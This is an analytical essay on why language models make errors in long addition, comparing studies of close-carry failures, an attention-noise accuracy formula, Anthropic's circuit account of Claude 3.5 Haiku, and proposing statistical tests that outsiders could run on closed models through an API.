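A noise level of 0.05, the value behind the error curve for Qwen3-4B in *The Shape of Addition*, would make a model fail at about one close carry in five, and a level of 0.005 would reduce that to about one in fifty. For a model as accurate as the second, the share of errors could rule out equal difficulty but would barely distinguish noisy carrying from lookahead. The overall error rate would distinguish those two better, because a model that guesses whenever the raw sum is 9 gets half of those carries wrong.

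### Whether close carries fail independently

To test their (1 − p)ⁿ model, in which each close carry fails independently with probability p, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and kept only those that the language model had answered correctly or with a close-carry error. They set p to match the overall error rate and then looked at how many close carries the language model got right before its first failure. If failures are independent, the probability of exactly i successes followed by a failure is:

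P(i) = p(1 − p)ⁱ

The observed distributions were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted at the final close carry. Bie and colleagues link this to a general rise in accuracy at the right-hand end of the answer.

The test is fairly easy to pass. If p is 2 per cent, the predicted chance of a first failure is 2 per cent at the first close carry and 1.5 per cent at the fifteenth, so the predicted curve is almost flat. Any mechanism that fails about equally often along the whole number would roughly match it. The result is evidence against a language model that adds accurately at first and then starts failing more often, because its failures would cluster towards the right.

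It also doesn't show that all close carries are equally hard. Suppose half of them fail 4 per cent of the time and the rest never fail. If the two kinds are randomly mixed, each close carry still has a 2 per cent chance of failing on average, and the first failures have the same distribution as before. The (1 − p)ⁿ model is therefore compatible with noisy carrying, where difficulty depends on the digits further to the right. To test whether difficulty varies, one would have to sort the close carries by those digits.

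### Noise that builds up with length

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue that models fail at long, repetitive tasks because of small errors in attention. This explanation doesn't depend on carries. Each step of column addition needs only two digits and a carry. If a model also gives a little weight to irrelevant digits, each one adds a small error, and longer numbers have more irrelevant digits. When the combined error passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token.

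To turn this into a formula, they compare the language model with an imaginary transformer that does the task perfectly. Let c be the length of the operands. The largest difference between the two while they write an answer has q components, each drawn from a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σc. The answer is right if the squares of these components add up to less than τ², where τ is the threshold. Since only the ratio of σ to τ matters, they combine the two into a noise rate, r = qσ²/τ². The accuracy is then:

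Accuracy = P(χ² < q/(rc²))

Here χ² is the sum of the squares of q values from the standard normal distribution. (Raju and Netrapalli write the same probability with an incomplete gamma function.) They interpret q as the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong, such as towards a neighbouring digit. When q is 2, the formula reduces to:

Accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table shows this curve for r = 0.004, together with a curve for a model that fails at each digit with the same probability. The second curve uses the failure probability that makes the two agree at 20 digits:

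| Digits in each operand | Attention noise | Independent errors at each digit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83% |
| 10 | 92% | 68% |
| 20 | 46% | 46% |
| 40 | 14% | 22% |

Under the noise formula, accuracy stays close to 100 per cent for short numbers and then falls quickly, whereas independent errors would reduce it from the start. Raju and Netrapalli report that independent errors at each output token do not fit their data well, although they show no fitted curve for comparison. They also give a theoretical reason to doubt independence, which is that the same slightly faulty attention settings apply throughout the answer, so an error at one step makes later errors more likely.

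They tested the formula on eight tasks, usually with 200 prompts at each length, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. For ordinary addition, it fitted Flash (r = 0.0041, q = 1.54) and DeepSeek (r = 0.0039, q = 2.33), but they say it "fails completely" for Pro. They suspect that Pro switches between methods as the numbers get longer, which would make its errors erratic.

To check this, Raju and Netrapalli prompted the models to follow a fixed procedure: split each number into digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits, add each pair and then pass the carries along. The prompt avoided calling the task addition, to discourage the models from using a method they had already learned. All three models then followed the formula, they report. That supports their explanation for Pro, but the best fit for Pro has a q of 0.56, and it is hard to see what half a direction would mean.

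The formula's success on other tasks is a warning about what falling accuracy can show. One of the tasks was to reverse a list, which involves no arithmetic. The fitted values imply that accuracy falls to one half at roughly these lengths:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 20 digits | 20 digits |
| Addition with a fixed procedure | 25 digits | 35 digits |
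| Reversing a list | 65 items | 70 items |

Accuracy falls with length even when there is nothing to carry, so a drop in accuracy on longer additions is not evidence of trouble with carries. But both models can reverse lists much longer than the numbers they can add, so addition must have some further source of error, and close carries could be part of it.

The evidence that attention is the cause is indirect, because Raju and Netrapalli measured accuracy against length and did not examine attention inside the models. Their formula assumes that the small errors from different tokens tend to push in the same direction, so their combined standard deviation grows in proportion to c. If the errors were unrelated, it would grow with the square root of c. Averaged over all tasks and models, the two versions of the formula fit equally well. Raju and Netrapalli chose the first because it gives values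 of q that are easier to interpret.

### Two explanations that can both be true

The dispute over independence is partly about different quantities. Bie and colleagues assume that failures are independent at each close carry, while Raju and Netrapalli reject independence at each output token. The two are closely related in random sums, though. If 19 per cent of columns are close carries and each fails with probability p, the average accuracy for operands of length c is approximately:

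Accuracy = (1 − 0.19p)ᶜ

This has the same shape as the curve that Raju and Netrapalli reject, so a fixed p can't explain their results by itself. The two studies could be reconciled if p rises with length. Failures could then be independent within sums of one length, as Bie and colleagues found, while accuracy fell faster than it would with a fixed p. Bie and colleagues examined only sums with 15 close carries, so their test doesn't show whether p changes. Alternatively, other errors may bend the curve. Raju and Netrapalli count every wrong answer, including misalignments, which Bie and colleagues left out of their test.

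Attention noise is also a natural explanation for misalignment. If a model attends to a digit one place away from the right one, it adds the wrong pair. An experiment by Raju and Netrapalli fits this idea, although it used multiplication. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that a 7 in the hundreds place became 7x², and then to multiply the polynomials. Labelling each digit's place like this raised Flash's accuracy above that of Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

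Their formula doesn't predict which digit will be wrong, so it can't explain why Claude's errors cluster at close carries. An experiment could separate the effects of length and close carries by keeping all the operands at 40 digits and varying the number of close carries. Accuracy should fall as that number rises if close carries matter, and stay the same if only length does. Changing the length while keeping the number of close carries fixed would show whether each close carry becomes harder in a longer number.

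### Hidden steps and newer models

The studies allowed different amounts of written working. GPT-3.5 answered Singh and Strouse's sums directly, apart from the tests in which it first copied out the problem, so its errors come from the forward passes that wrote the answer. Raju and Netrapalli turned on reasoning for all three of their models. Bie and colleagues told their models to write just the answer. They describe them as frontier reasoning models but don't report the reasoning settings, so some of those models' errors may come from a mistake in hidden reasoning text.

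Close-carry errors can still indicate the order in which a model wrote its digits. A model that writes out column addition from the right computes each carry before using it, so it has no obvious reason to make more errors when a column sums to 10 than when it sums to 15. If its errors still cluster at column sums of 9 and 10, it probably wrote those digits from left to right and had to predict the carries. Misalignment errors don't allow this inference, because a model can lose its place just as easily while copying digits into its working.

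All the closed models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Close enough?*, which appeared in October 2026, includes newer open models such as Qwen3.5-2B, but it tests multiplication and uses only small models, so it can't show whether current closed models still fail at close carries in addition. Repeating Bie and colleagues' test on a current closed model would take 10,000 short prompts. A useful repeat would also record how much reasoning the model did before each answer.

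## Whether tests through an API can check a claim about a closed model's internals

Anthropic's account of the parallel pathways and the largest study of wrong answers hardly overlap. Lindsey and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers in a single forward pass. Bie and colleagues did not test that model, and most of their sums were much longer:

| | Anthropic's account | Bie and colleagues' study |
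|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Opus 4.1 and models from OpenAI and Google |
| Operands | 0 to 99 | 1 to 100 digits |
| Working | One forward pass | Reasoning settings not reported |
| Errors | None in 10,000 sums | About 18,000 that fit a misalignment or a close carry |

Only 200 of the 10,000 sums that each model received had operands of one or two digits. The errors that Singh and Strouse report come from OpenAI's models, and those that Raju and Netrapalli report come from Gemini and DeepSeek, so neither set supplies the missing data.

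Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" because they show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but don't guarantee that it operates in others. If someone found that Haiku carries when it adds six-digit numbers, the account of how it adds 36+59 could still be correct. Errors on long sums could refute only a broader claim, such as that Haiku uses the two pathways whenever it adds.

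### Access to Claude 3.5 Haiku

Public API access to Haiku has ended, so the public can no longer run the obvious test, which is to send it longer sums and study its mistakes. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists its retirement date as 19 February 2026, and requests to a retired model fail. Cloud companies that offer Anthropic's models set their own dates. AWS's *Model lifecycle* lists 19 June 2026 for Amazon Bedrock, after which a customer would need a private arrangement with the provider. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists 5 July 2026.

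Anthropic recommends Claude Haiku 4.5 as the replacement, but errors from that model would not test a claim about its predecessor.

Bie and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.1 are also becoming hard to repeat. Anthropic retired the model from its own API on 5 August 2026. AWS will offer it until 8 January 2027, according to *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, but only to existing customers, who may lose access after 15 days without using it.

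Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model cuts off researchers who are studying it. It has committed to preserving the models' weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and hopes to make past models publicly available again. Anthropic could therefore still test Haiku or let someone else do so.

### Getting errors out of an accurate model

Access alone would not be enough, because Haiku made no mistakes on the sums that Anthropic's researchers studied. However, a model can always rank the right answer first and still give some probability to wrong ones. APIs usually pick tokens with a little randomness, so they sometimes return a wrong answer. If wrong answers had a combined probability of one in a thousand for each sum, sending all 10,000 sums once would produce about ten errors, all within the range that the account covers.

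At the same error rate, a tester would have to send a single sum, such as 36+59, about 3,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. An API that returns token probabilities can show the model's second most likely token after one request, as OpenAI's did when Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5. If an API returns only text, the tester has to estimate the probabilities by counting how often each answer appears.

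Testers are also losing control over the randomness of replies. Anthropic removes the temperature setting and two related controls in the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Even under earlier versions, these controls can't be changed from their defaults for Claude 4.7 and later models. A tester can't turn the randomness up to see less likely answers more often, or turn it off to see only the most likely one. A wrong reply could be an accident of sampling or the model's most likely answer, and the tester can find out which only by repeating the request.

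A tester could also get errors on small numbers by embedding the addition in other text. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 + 9 active in a table of monthly costs, where one entry is $26,880 and the next is $35,820. A tester could write similar tables, or citations to invented journals that require adding a volume number to a founding year. Models would probably make more mistakes on these than on plain sums, but some of the extra errors would come from detecting that the text calls for addition and finding the numbers to add, not from the addition itself. Lindsey and colleagues leave the question of how models do this to future research.

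### Hidden working and unknown tokens

A test of a single forward pass also requires a model that answers without hidden reasoning or tools. The prompt can't guarantee this, so the tester has to use the API's settings. If the API reports how many tokens each reply used, the tester can check for hidden reasoning, because a two-digit answer that used two hundred tokens did not come from one pass.

Token counts can also reveal part of an undisclosed tokenizer. Bie and colleagues used them to work out that Claude Opus 4.1 reads digits in groups of up to three. But the counts don't show whether the model groups digits from the left or the right, because a seven-digit number takes three tokens either way (123|456|7 or 1|234|567). Adding commas, which changed GPT-3.5's errors, could help determine the direction. If a model groups digits from the left, commas that force groups from the right should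 change which digits it gets wrong. The direction doesn't matter for sums of two-digit numbers if Haiku's tokenizer works like Opus 4.1's, because each number then fits into one token.

### Claude's explanation of its own method

A closed model's answers to questions about itself are another kind of behavioural evidence. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had carried the 1. They traced the features behind the 95 in this conversation and found the same ones as in the plain sum, so Haiku had not switched methods for the chat.

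This reply is very weak evidence that Haiku carries digits when it adds. If Haiku learned from people how to explain addition, as Anthropic suggests, it would probably give this explanation whatever method it used internally. For the same reason, the reply is not evidence against carrying. All the evidence for a different method comes from the graph and the interventions.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model can add without insight into how it does so. That conclusion depends on the graph, which leaves out part of the model's computation, possibly including some carrying. They also report only one exchange, so we don't know how often Haiku gives this explanation. The question "how did you get that?" is also ambiguous. Teachers often use it to ask for a justification, and the carrying method does justify 95.

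Asking a newer model how it adds would not show whether the claim is true. Anthropic published its account in March 2025, and the training data of later models may include articles about it. If one of these models answered that it estimates the total while working out the last digit, it might only be repeating those articles.

Researchers could use an open model to test how well a model's explanations of its own arithmetic reflect its method. They would disable one of the model's pathways, ask it how it got its answers, and compare the replies with those from before. If the explanation stayed the same even though the method had changed, it was never evidence about the method.

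### What a wrong answer can hide

A wrong answer doesn't show everything a model worked out before writing it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied how Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, added three-digit numbers. They used 800 sums, half of which the model had answered correctly, and trained probes on its activity just before it wrote the hundreds digit, where most of its errors occurred.

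In the last few layers, the better probes could read the digit the model was about to write with roughly 92 per cent accuracy. Probes trained to find the correct digit were also right more than 90 per cent of the time. The model itself wrote the correct digit only about half the time, so these probes must have found it in at least four-fifths of the sums that the model got wrong.

Sun and colleagues considered whether the probes might be doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, probes could already read each digit of the operands with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, but they could read the correct answer only much later in the network. A probe that could add should have found the answer at layer 5. This control is good but not decisive, because a probe that can't add two numbers from scratch might still be able to combine a column sum with an uncertain carry. Sun and colleagues think the probes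 probably refine partial, noisy information rather than read a clean copy of the right answer.

It is hard to tell from a model's text alone where an addition error arose. Suppose that, when adding 147 and 255, one model fails to work out the carry into the hundreds, while another works it out but doesn't use it when writing the digit. Both would write 302 instead of 402. *The Shape of Addition* reports that the correct digit and the wrong one are both readable in Qwen3-4B's internals, so Gemma is not a special case.

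Token probabilities would give an outsider a little more information than the output text alone. When GPT-3.5 made mistakes at token boundaries, the correct token was always the second most probable. This would show an outsider that the model had nearly got the digit right, but not why it had failed.

### Two algorithms that leave different traces

A model's outputs can sometimes show which mechanism it uses, even when every answer is right. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained tiny networks on addition modulo 59. Some learned the Clock algorithm, which adds angles, and others learned a different method that the researchers named the Pizza algorithm.

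Both methods place the numbers around a circle. The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two operands. On a circle of 12 numbers, the halfway points for all pairs that add to 8 lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the total by working out which line the point is on. This is like finding which slice of a pizza the point falls in. The method fails if the operands are directly opposite each other, because their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines meet.

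The weakness shows up in the scores that a network gives to possible answers. Let a and b be the operands, c a possible answer, and w the angle between neighbouring numbers. For one circle, the scores are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))  
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the right answer, a + b − c is zero or a full turn, so the Clock score is always 1. The Pizza score still depends on how far apart the operands are. With 12 numbers, w is 30 degrees, and four pairs that add up to 8 give:

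| Sum | Difference between the operands | Clock score for 8 | Pizza score for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4+4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3+5 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2+6 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1+7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Real networks use several circles at once, so a pair of operands that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. The networks can therefore answer correctly while their scores still vary with the difference between the operands. Zhong and colleagues measured the fraction of the variation in the right answer's score that remained among sums whose operands had the same difference. A value near 0 means the difference almost entirely determines the score. Their main Pizza network scored 0.17 and their main Clock network 0.85.

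They also damaged both networks by removing all but one circle. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall, and to zero for certain differences between the operands. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The damage made a subtle pattern in the scores show up in the wrong answers, where anyone could see it from the text alone.

The example is encouraging, but Zhong and colleagues had complete scores from networks that only did addition. An API that returned token probabilities would show some of the same pattern, because the Pizza factor also shrinks the gaps between the scores of different answers. With text alone, a tester would see only that both networks were nearly always right. Zhong and colleagues also found networks with more complicated methods, so a score pattern that rules out the Clock doesn't by itself establish that a network uses the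 Pizza.

There is also some dispute about whether these are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks and argues that, at a more abstract level, it does the same thing as a Clock network. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several groups together leave only one. This is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one reconstruct a number from its remainders. On this view, the scores distinguish two ways of carrying out one algorithm.

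A tester of a closed model has to decide which level of description to test. The claim "Haiku keeps size and last digit separate" is broad enough that both the Clock algorithm and a collection of heuristics could satisfy it. Haiku's wrong answers might support this claim without showing how the model computes the size or the last digit.

### A test that outsiders could run

Researchers outside the company can't damage a closed model's pathways, but they can damage an open model's and use the resulting errors as a reference. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for this kind of work. It produces attribution graphs for several open models and lets users change the activity of features and see how the output changes. Its developers have used it to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, but not addition.

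A workable test would go as follows:

1. Trace the open model's circuit on a few hundred sums, identify its features with operand plots, and confirm their roles by intervention. If the model has no separate pathways for size and last digit, choose another model.
2. Weaken one pathway at a time, by different amounts, and record every wrong answer. As a control, weaken the same number of unrelated features.
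3. Use half of the sums to learn what errors each kind of damage causes. Then check whether those patterns identify the damaged pathway in the other half, and in a second open model.
4. Publish the predictions before contacting the closed model. They should include the sums, the errors that count, the rule for deciding between the accounts, and the point at which the test stops.
5. Send the sums to a dated version of the closed model in random order, with reasoning and tools switched off, and apply the rule.

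The second step also needs a model that carries, because errors from damaged size and last-digit pathways are hard to interpret without errors from damaged carrying for comparison. Qwen3-4B is a reasonable candidate. Researchers could add noise to the activity that the probes in *The Shape of Addition* use to detect the carry, but they would first have to show that the model uses this activity to carry.

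Of the two models Anthropic's developers used, Llama-3.2-1b is probably the better match for Claude, because it can write 95 as one token, whereas Gemma 2 has to produce the 9 before the 5. But Llama-3.2-1b is very small, and if it adds badly even when undamaged, its ordinary mistakes will obscure the effects of the damage.

The interventions on Haiku were also much more drastic than whatever causes a model's mistakes on ordinary sums, because they reversed whole groups of features. Milder interventions are a better guide to those mistakes, if they produce enough errors to study.

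These experiments would remove some of the guesswork from the predictions. For example, weakening the size pathway in an open model would show how that model combines an estimate with a last digit when the two don't match, though Claude might combine them differently.

The third step is the most likely to fail. If researchers can't identify the damaged pathway from the errors in an open model, where they know the answer, they have no reason to trust the same inference in a closed one. That would still be a useful result, and getting it would require no API requests.

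### How many errors the test needs

A test could use pairs of sums with the same answer, such as 151+251, which has a carry into the hundreds, and 101+301, which doesn't. The wrong answer 302 should be equally common for both sums under the size account, but should occur almost only for 151+251 under the carrying account. To allow for errors with other causes, we can assume that only 80 per cent of these wrong answers would come from 151+251 under the carrying account.

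The tester sends equal numbers of each kind of sum and stops after 30 errors. If k of the 30 come from sums with the carry, the likelihood ratio in favour of carrying is:

(0.8ᵏ × 0.2³⁰⁻ᵏ) / 0.5³⁰

If 24 of the 30 errors come from sums with the carry, the result favours the carrying account by about 325 to one. If 15 do, it favours the size-estimate account by about 800 to one. A count of 20 favours carrying by only 1.3 to one, so the published rule should treat 19 to 21 as undecided. A tester who had to choose, and counted 20 or more as carrying, would be wrong about 5 per cent of the time if the size-estimate account were true and 3 per cent of the time if the carrying account were true.

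The number of requests depends on how often the model makes this error. If the rates are p₁ for sums with the carry and p₂ for sums without it, the expected number of pairs is 30/(p₁ + p₂). Under the carrying account, with p₂ a quarter of p₁, this gives:

| Error rate with the carry | Error rate without it | Pairs of sums | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25% | 480 | 960 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
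| 0.1% | 0.025% | 24,000 | 48,000 |

A research group could afford even the last row, but it might run out of suitable sums. Suppose the total must have three digits and end in 00 to 04, so that a small error in the estimate can change the hundreds digit. There are then only 540 ways to add two three-digit numbers without a carry, counting both orders. That is enough for an error rate of 5 per cent but not for 2 per cent. Repeating the sums would not help, because a model that gets a sum wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, so the errors would not be independent.

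Longer numbers provide more than enough sums, but they make the test less like the two-digit additions that Anthropic's researchers traced. Another weakness is that the zeros in sums such as 101+301 might reduce the number of errors when the size pathway is at fault. Testing the damaged open model would show whether they do.

If the closed model's errors match those of an open model with a weakened size pathway, they are the errors we would expect from Anthropic's account, and it is less plausible that the closed model adds by carrying. The match would not show that the closed model contains the same features, because a mechanism that nobody has damaged or described might produce the same errors.

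### Predictions from the developer

A developer could make a stronger test possible without giving outsiders access to the network. It could measure the model's internal features for a sum's size and last digit, then use those measurements to predict which sums the model will get wrong and what it will answer. Outsiders could check the predictions through the API.

The developer would have to commit to a program that makes a prediction for any sum before outsiders choose the sums. A list of predicted errors would not be enough, because the developer could produce one by running the model on many sums and noting its mistakes. Outsiders could compare the program's predictions with those of a simple rule based on the carry potential, which requires no access to the model. If the program did no better than that rule, the developer's measurements would have added nothing to what outsiders can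 work out from the operands. If it did much better, outsiders would still need to know that it relied on the measurements and was not just fitted to a large collection of the model's past mistakes.
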